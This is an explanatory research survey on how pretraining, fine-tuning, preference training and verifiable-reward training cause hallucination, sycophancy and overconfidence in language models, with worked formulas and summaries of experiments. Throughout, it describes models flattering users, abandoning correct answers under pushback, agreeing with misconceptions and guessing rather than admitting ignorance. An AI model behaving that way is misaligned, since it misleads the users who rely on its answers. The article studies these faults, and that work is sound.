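# How training objectives shape hallucination, sycophancy and overconfidence in language models

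## What are the training signals, and what faults are they said to cause?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. Developers turn this program into a chat assistant by training it in stages, using different signals: text to copy, people's judgements of which answer is better, agreement among the model's own answers, or a check against the truth. Researchers have blamed these signals for three faults in the finished assistant. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Overconfidence means that the model is right less often than its confidence implies.

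### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and produces the base model. The developer feeds the model a large body of text and adjusts its parameters to lower

loss = average of −log p(text).

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token in the training text adds to the model's loss, and adds more the lower the probability the model gave it. The loss does not measure whether the text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that minimising this loss would produce some false statements even if the training text contained none.

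Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to example answers written for particular prompts:

loss = average of −log p(answer | prompt).

The model now achieves a low loss by copying whoever wrote the examples. If the examples always give an answer, the model learns to always give one too, even when it doesn't know the answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one cause of hallucination.

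Preference training works from comparisons. A rater sees two answers, y and y′, to a prompt x and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the developer first fits a reward model to these choices, which gives any answer a score r. The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of one point therefore stands for winning 73% of comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

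maximise: average r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution lies from the other. A large β means hard optimisation and a weak penalty; many other authors use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse. The penalty is there, as *OpenRLHF* (2024), a description of training software, explains, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, which is only an estimate of what raters like. The ideal solution has a simple form:

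π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero however well it would score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r gives (1/β) · log(π/π₀) plus a constant, so the developer can substitute this expression for r and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. Preference training, with or without a separate reward model, is usually said to cause sycophancy. If raters like to hear that they are right, training rewards agreement, and Shapira and colleagues prove when optimisation then amplifies sycophancy.

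Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the score from an answer key or a checking program:

r = 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 otherwise.

An admission of ignorance earns the same 0 as a mistake. Critics therefore accuse this signal of teaching models to guess.

Some questions have no answer key. For these, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, draw many answers from the model itself (64 per question in their main experiments) and let the commonest one stand in for the key:

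r = 1 if the answer matches the commonest sample, 0 otherwise.

This is a self-consistency reward. Its obvious risk is a popular mistake.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by applying SFT, training a reward model, and then running reinforcement learning against it. *Tulu 3* (2024), the recipe for a family of open models, put RLVR last, after SFT and preference training, and used a different kind of data for each stage. This sequence is common but not universal. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the open model family Olmo 3 includes versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and its RLVR stage drops the KL penalty. Recent systems also increasingly mix the signals, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*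 (2026).

### Telling the faults apart

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model didn't know the date and made up answers that nobody had suggested, which is hallucination without sycophancy.

A model can be factually sycophantic only when the user takes a position. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false stance conveyed in the prompt, and exclude errors the model would make without it. To separate the two, an experimenter has to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) do this by adding one line, such as "I think the answer is B", above a multiple-choice question. They look for sycophancy only on questions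 the model gets right without the line.

Yao and colleagues also split the result into two quantities: the right answer's initial lead and how far the user's remark shifts it. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia puts 70% on Canberra and 20% on Sydney. Canberra's lead is log(70/20), or 1.25. The user then says "I think it's Sydney", and the probabilities change to 35% and 50%, which makes the lead −0.36. The remark has shifted the lead by 1.61, more than its initial size, so the answer flips. A second model that started at 95% and 2% would keep its answer after the same shift. Counting only flips would make the second model look less open to influence, though the remark moved both models equally. Yao and colleagues think this partly explains why earlier studies disagree about where sycophancy comes from.

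Some tests of sycophancy have no right answer. Only one of the three benchmarks in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) counts correct answers that a model abandons under pressure. The others count agreement with a user's political or philosophical opinions, and habits such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise, so a model can score high on them without saying anything false.

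A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, so its error rate alone doesn't show whether it is overconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time is overconfident if its stated confidence is always 99%, while a model that is right only 30% of the time is not overconfident if its stated confidence is 30%.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and computes

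ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. If it gets 35 of the first group right (70%) and 25 of the second (50%), its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, so the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points on average. An underconfident model could have the same ECE, because the formula takes absolute values.

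A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence is uninformative. If the model above gave 60% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a user could no longer tell its better answers from its worse ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point and uses the Brier score alongside ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A constant 60% would give a Brier score of 0.24, while stating 70% and 50% for the two groups would give a slightly better 0.23. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists two other weaknesses: ECE depends on the number of groups chosen, and uniformly high confidence gives a misleadingly low ECE when accuracy is high anyway.

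Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree. One measure is the probability the model assigns to each token as it writes, which most users never see. Another is the confidence the model states in its text, such as "I am 80% sure". Such a statement is itself generated text, and *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that ordinary training does not explicitly teach models to state their confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds hedging and refusal as a third, behavioural measure, and notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

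### One question under every signal

Suppose a user says "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney", and over many samples the model answers Sydney 50% of the time, Canberra (the right answer) 35% of the time, and "I don't know" 15% of the time. Each training signal changes these shares according to the scores it assigns to the replies. The table shows the new shares, calculated using the closed form given earlier with β set to 1.

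Imitation trains the model to match the frequencies of replies in its training text, without scoring individual replies. If ten replies to a remark about Australia's capital include six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one "I don't know", the loss is lowest when the model reproduces those proportions, including the wrong answers. If all ten replies came from careful experts, the target would be 100% Canberra.

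We assume that the rater who likes agreement prefers "Sydney" to either of the other replies in 73% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of one point.

| Signal | Score for Sydney / Canberra / "I don't know" | New shares |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 50% / 35% / 15% |
| Imitation of the ten replies | none | 30% / 60% / 10% |
| Majority vote | 1 / 0 / 0 | 73% / 19% / 8% |
| Rater who likes agreement | 1 / 0 / 0 | 73% / 19% / 8% |
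| Correct answer pays 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 31% / 59% / 9% |
| The same, and an error costs 1 | −1 / 1 / 0 | 14% / 74% / 12% |

The vote and the rater give the same result for unrelated reasons. This rater would have rewarded "Canberra" if the user had said it, while the vote rewards whatever answer the model gives most often. Repeating the vote with the new model makes Sydney more likely still. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular false answer is rewarded and then gains votes from round to round. Calibration gets worse, because the model's probability on Sydney has gone from 50% to 88% and the answer is still wrong.

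Both rewards for correctness favour Canberra, but they differ in their effect on "I don't know". The plain reward gives 0 to both "I don't know" and Sydney, so their probabilities shrink by the same proportion. A penalty for errors makes Sydney less likely and leaves more probability for "I don't know". The difference is clearer if the model never answers Canberra, and instead says Sydney 85% of the time and "I don't know" 15% of the time. The plain reward then changes nothing, whereas the penalty roughly doubles the share of "I don't know", to 32%.

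Wei and colleagues compare rewards of this kind in training. Their algorithm subtracts the average reward of a small group of sampled answers from each answer's reward and divides by the group's spread, so their plain reward of +1 and −1 is equivalent to 1 and 0. If a group consists of one error and one "I don't know", the plain reward gives both −1 and the model learns nothing from them. The three-level reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so it ranks the admission above the error. By Kalai and colleagues' calculation, the penalty of 1 also means that a guess is worth making only when it is more likely right than wrong.

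### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Training on the vote and training on the rater produced identical models, so the signal used can't be identified from the resulting model alone. Much of the argument over training signals centers on this difficulty.

The best way to isolate a signal's effect is to start from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training) and change only the signal. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had been through SFT and dropped a correct answer under a user's pushback about 12% of the time. After DPO on pairs in which a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one, the rate rose to 35%. With the labels swapped, on the same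 prompts and texts, it fell to 0.6%. Only the labels for which answer was better had changed, so they must have caused the difference. Plain SFT on the preferred answers of the full preference dataset produced less than half the rise that DPO did, though this comparison is slightly less clean because DPO also uses the rejected answers.

Even a clean experiment's result holds only for the model and data tested, so there is no single effect of DPO to report. On the open model Tülu 3, Blank and colleagues found that the developers' original DPO stage lowered the rate a little, while DPO on pairs from the large and small models more than doubled it.

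Comparing the checkpoints of one training run takes fewer resources and shows when a fault appears, but it cannot show that the objective of that stage is responsible, because developers change the data along with the objective. In the three open model families that Yang and colleagues follow, the SFT stage used about 7, 17 and 43 times as many examples as the preference stage, so a larger shift during SFT could come from the amount of data alone. Models that had already undergone preference training also wrote a sizeable part of the SFT examples, so models may learn raters' preferences by imitating those examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Earlier stages also limit the effect that later ones can have. One of their models already sided with users' opinions 92% of the time after SFT, which left little room for preference training to increase that rate.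 Stage names can also be misleading. The SFT stage of the Olmo 3 chat model starts from a checkpoint that had already gone through SFT on reasoning, not from the base model.

Comparisons of finished models are weaker evidence still. Assistants from different companies differ in training text, size, examples, raters and every stage of training at once, and companies often keep the details secret. Size alone can outweigh the other differences. Blank and colleagues found the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 22.5 times as sycophantic as the 0.6-billion version. Such comparisons can show that a fault is widespread or tends to accompany a certain kind of training, and can suggest what to test next.

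Theory can isolate the effect of the objective completely, but it relies on assumptions. The closed form above is exact for an idealized model that can set its answers to each prompt independently. Real algorithms approximate it at best, and only when they run close to convergence. The formula also takes the scores as given. If agreement earns a higher score, the formula shows how much agreement will increase, but we need measurements to learn whether real raters score that way.

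## Why do models state falsehoods before they receive any feedback?

A base model is trained only to predict text, so its falsehoods can't come from raters or graders. Some repeat mistakes in its training text. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would state falsehoods even if all its training text were true, because of what predicting text well requires.

The training loss is severe when a model gives a true sentence almost no probability. A good predictor must therefore leave some probability for sentences like "X was born on 7 March", even when X is not in its training data. Because it has no information about which date is right, it has to spread that probability over the whole year. When the model then generates birthdays for such people, about 364 in 365 are wrong.

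### From writing text to checking it

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text comes only from V. They then imagine a test in which half the items are real text and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Their theorem relates the model's score on the test to the errors it makes when it writes:

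err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a calibration gap. Let T be the texts that the model accepts. Then δ is the difference between the share of the model's own writing that falls in T and the share of real text that does.

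To prove this, suppose the model rejects some real text. If δ is zero, the model must generate rejected texts as often as they occur in real text. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are few valid texts and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. The model also generates each error it wrongly accepts with at least twice the probability that error has in the test, which gives the factor of 2.

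Suppose the texts state the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the model has learned 500 of them. There are 1,000 true sentences and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each learned birthday a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 500 people, it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just under the threshold. The model therefore classifies the other 500 true sentences as false. These are its only errors, and they make up a quarter of the test. The gap δ is zero because the learned birthdays make up half of both the real text and the model's output. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.25 − 1/364, or 49.7%. The actual rate is 49.9%.

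### What calibration means here, and how a model escapes

Calibration in this theorem compares how often the model produces certain texts with how often people write them, at a single threshold. This differs from the match between confidence and accuracy described earlier. The requirement is also weak, because a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would satisfy it without distinguishing true texts from false ones.

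Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make δ small. If the probabilities of all accepted texts are multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has size δ at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not finished. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but that finding concerns multiple-choice questions, not text the model writes freely.

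The calibration term also shows how a model can avoid stating falsehoods. The table compares four models that have had access to the same 500 birthdays. In this comparison, "I don't know" counts as a valid text that never occurs in training.

| Model | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses a date for the other 500 people | 49.9% | 0 |
| Writes only the 500 birthdays it knows | 0% | 0.5 |
| Writes the 500 it knows, otherwise "I don't know" | 0% | 0.5 |
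| Always writes "I don't know" | 0% | 1 |

The three models that make no errors are useless as predictors of text, because each gives zero probability to true sentences about the other 500 people and so has infinite pretraining loss. But the third is what a user would want. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They give a separate explanation for why it survives later training, which is that tests reward guessing.

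Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not fix the problem, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in Nature. Their theorem already allows for error-free text with plenty of abstentions. If people answer "I don't know" one time in ten, a calibrated model also does so one time in ten and still produces dates the rest of the time.

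### Facts that appear once

The example assumed that the model had missed half of the birthdays. Nobody can list what is missing from a real corpus, but we can estimate how much is missing with a classical method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new is roughly the number of items that have appeared exactly once so far, divided by the total number drawn. If many items have appeared only once, many more have probably not appeared at all.

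Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to hallucination. They considered arbitrary facts, whose truth nobody could work out from other text, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Under their assumptions, with 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · |facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√n,

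where n is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about. The theorem needs a regularity condition, roughly that no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the others. It also leaves out prompts and "I don't know". The later work adds both and derives a version of the older result from the valid-or-invalid test.

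In the newer version, the singleton rate sr is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. If each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others, then with 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%. Subtracting 0.5 points for the second term and 1.5 for the third leaves a bound of 18%, less any miscalibration. With only a million mentions the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the bound falls below 8%, so the authors' rule of thumb that 20% singletons means at least 20% hallucinations holds only for very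 large samples.

The number of singletons is an estimate of how often the next question will be about someone the model has never read about. The singletons are not themselves the errors, since a model may well remember a birthday it read once. The rate therefore applies when questions ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, and Einstein appears there far more often than a village postman. Users who ask mostly about obscure people should see more errors.

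For arbitrary facts, the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so statistics alone does not explain a higher rate.

### Errors with other causes

The singleton bound does not explain every false statement. Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, in CVs, catalogues and reference lists. By the same logic, models should seldom invent references, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to the model, arguing that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

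The valid-or-invalid test also covers cases where a model represents something badly, because the model will then misclassify it too. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The training text wasn't missing any facts in this case, but the model reads text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1. Other errors come from hard computation. No feasible amount of training lets a model decrypt a well-encrypted message, so any answer except "I don't know" will almost certainly be wrong.

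The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it doesn't cover falsehoods that a model learns from that text. A model trained on many repetitions of a popular myth has learned the text correctly and will repeat the myth. Later training reduces some of these errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues also mention errors on questions unlike anything in training, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead.

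### Objections and tests

Most of the simplifying assumptions do not weaken the argument. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when the training text contains errors, when a fact can be stated in several ways, or when users' questions differ from the training data. The definition of truth is a more serious problem. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents could produce, with no notion of truth beyond the text. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

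The forum post *Paper close reading* suggests that the link between writing and classifying may be trivial, because any model becomes a classifier once someone sets a threshold on its probabilities. The post covers only the abstract and introduction, but it correctly guesses the method. The theorem alone also predicts little, because computing err_iiv requires knowing what the model has failed to learn. The singleton rate is more informative because anyone with the corpus can count it. The post also questions whether purely random facts are the main source of hallucination and raises the issue of model capacity, which the paper discusses only in general terms, under poor models. The theory is a bad fit for the post's example of a chatbot that solves a quadratic equation correctly until the last line and then gets a sign wrong, because that mistake doesn't come from uncertainty about a fact.

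The post also repeats the question about Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 replied that they didn't know. DeepSeek's chat model still invented a date three times in a row, but said it didn't know when the prompt explicitly offered that option. These results support the claim that later training can remove this kind of error. They don't contradict a theorem about base models, because the models tested are finished assistants.

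In a talk presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala called it "entirely theoretical", and the experiments in the Nature version are about how tests are scored, not pretraining. The main experimental check is Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They controlled the share of facts that appeared once by changing how often records were repeated. As that share increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

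As predicted, the hallucination rate rose with the singleton rate (the share of one-off facts), but it was only about half as high. This doesn't violate the bound, because miscalibration also rose and made up the difference. The singleton rate therefore overstates the minimum hallucination rate for a model that is not well calibrated. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide because the exact relationship varied with the model and the data.

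They also made models miscalibrated on purpose to test whether this would reduce hallucination. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples lowered hallucination by up to 40% without loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, and this result suggests that doing so increases hallucination. However, the large language models in these experiments learned the facts in fine-tuning, so nobody has yet shown the effect in full-scale pretraining. The article's listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, also share their initials and affiliations with Kalai and Vempala, which makes the article a less independent check than it might appear.

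### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

SFT applies the same loss to a much smaller set of example answers. The people or models that write these answers sometimes include facts that the model in training hasn't learned. Researchers had long suspected that copying such answers trains a model to state things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. To separate known facts from unknown ones, they put each factual question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size that contained only correct answers but had different shares of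 unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its performance peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training there, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. With training stopped at that point, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to performance. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the facts, and its performance had dropped in proportion to the number of unknown facts in the data.

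The damage extended to things the model had known well. A version trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point on questions that the base model had always got right. After 50 passes it scored 55.8%. Training on well-known facts for just as long left the score above 98%. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted test accuracy closely (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / size of the set) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / size of the set).

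For a set that is half known and half unknown, this gives 40.6% once the model has learned the known half and 36.4% once it has also learned the unknown half. The best overall score, 43.6%, came from training on facts that the base model got right some of the time, rather than on the facts it knew best.

Gekhman and colleagues measured hallucination by wrong answers to short questions. Those errors show that the model lost access to facts it once had, but are little evidence of what it does when it never knew the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a model can't easily learn each unfamiliar answer separately, but can still lower its loss by learning what such answers look like in general. It learns the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all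 the unfamiliar examples, which they call a "blind guess", and uses it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. This is the birthday argument applied to the fine-tuning set instead of the training corpus.

To test this, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C. Both models still tended to choose the right letter on familiar questions.

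Kang and colleagues used trivia questions to test whether a model could learn to abstain. A model trained on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with the unfamiliar examples relabelled "I don't know", gave that response more often as the questions became less familiar. A third model saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions, and it abstained no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The labels therefore have to match what that model doesn't know. Admissions of ignorance in ordinary text reflect what their writers didn't know, which may be why adding more of them to pretraining data would not solve the problem.

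Both experiments kept the same imitation objective and changed only the examples, so they show that the harm depends on which answers the model imitates. A developer can avoid much of this harm by stopping training early, leaving out facts the model doesn't know, or relabelling them.

Later work has tried to explain why models lose known facts, which the blind guess does not obviously explain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier studies for mixing different types of knowledge in training and testing mainly on short questions without reference material, and it studies each type separately. It also describes a 2025 finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of the answer even in unrelated contexts. If a model has just learned that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard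 County, "Hubbard County" may then compete with the right answer to other questions. That would explain the drop from 95.6% to 55.8%, though Gekhman and colleagues did not test for it.

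## Do raters prefer agreement, and does training amplify that preference?

Researchers usually blame sycophancy on preference training because they assume that raters favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on Anthropic's preference data and reward models in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

Sharma and colleagues first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. The developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, but the researchers couldn't establish that the feedback was responsible by testing only the finished models, so they examined the feedback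 itself.

### What predicts a rater's choice

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature φ is +1 if the first answer has more of it, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature counts:

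P(rater prefers the first answer) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't in its training data, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, but the effects were small. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sixth of the data left out, and again with individual features hidden. Agreement was always among the strongest predictors, but in some runs an authoritative tone was a stronger one.

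The regression shows which qualities were associated with winning, but raters may not have wanted those qualities themselves. Some quality missing from the list might accompany agreement and explain part of its effect. The labels also came from GPT-4. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that current studies don't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

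### Persuasive errors against corrections

Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions, ranging from "climate change is a hoax" to "bodies are buried in the Hoover Dam". They ranked the misconceptions by difficulty, using the probability that Claude 2 gave each of being true. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The possible replies were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, the researchers sampled 4,096 replies from a model told to agree and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

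The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the reply that agreed with a misconception above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. This figure probably overstates the preference for agreement, because the agreeing reply included supporting arguments and the correction did not. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

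Five crowd-workers without internet access made the same comparison for each pair. They too usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user whose belief was in question, so their errors probably reflect the difficulty of spotting a well-argued falsehood more than a liking for flattery. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that some of its "misconceptions" may be true.

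### Mixed results from optimisation

If a reward model favours agreement, optimising a model harder for its scores should make the model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this partly with best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N optimises harder without changing the model itself. They also tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 and an earlier assistant with 52 billion parameters.

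| Optimisation | Kinder feedback on text the user likes | Answers shift towards the user's suggestion | Repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model | rose | fell | fell |
| Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | rose | no rise reported | rose |
| Reinforcement learning, 52-billion model | rose | rose | no clear trend |

Only biased feedback increased every time. The two decreases under best-of-N are evidence against the claim that optimising for human preferences always increases sycophancy. But the reward model was far from ideal. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before scoring, the same reward model consistently chose less sycophantic answers. They also used the reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model told to agree with the hardest misconceptions.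 The chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always ranks truthful answers higher.

Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning started, which fits the early findings Yao and colleagues mention of sycophancy in pretrained models. Sharma and colleagues therefore concluded only that human preferences are part of the cause.

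### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a reward model increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. They first treat the reward as fixed. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the closed form given earlier, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β·r)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's answers. The new share of agreeing answers is therefore the average of A · e^(β·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share gives their first theorem:

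change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z.

The covariance is positive if the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(β·r) than its other answers.

The result is easier to use in another form. Let p be the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ the average of e^(β·r) among them, and m₀ the average among the other answers. Then

new share = p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀).

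Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting answer. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^β, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β.

| Starting share of agreement | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 53% |

At β = 1 the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 2.7 in both rows. They go from 1:1 to 2.7:1 for the model that starts at 50%, and from 1:49 to about 1:18 for the model that starts at 2%, which still corrects far more often than it agrees. The change in the share is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the first model and about 0.02 for the second. Amplification is therefore greatest when the starting model agrees about as often as it corrects. Shapira and colleagues say that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly changes, but the last column shows that it does change under strong enough optimisation.

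Strong optimisation can also turn a small bias into a large one. The largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression, a win rate of 56%, corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With that gap, a model that starts out agreeing half the time would agree 56% of the time at β = 1 and 92% at β = 10.

Real scores vary within each group of answers, and this variation matters more as β grows. When β is small, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the theorem reduces to

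change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers).

The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap. Under weak optimisation, its sign alone determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind. As a numerical example, suppose that all agreeing answers score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and an excellent 1% score 5. The mean gap is 0.95 in favour of agreement. From an even split, agreement rises to 60% at β = 0.5 but drops to 3% at β = 2, because the excellent corrections now receive almost all the probability. If the exceptional answers instead defended the user's mistake, strong optimisation would increase sycophancy even though the average correction scored higher.

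Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

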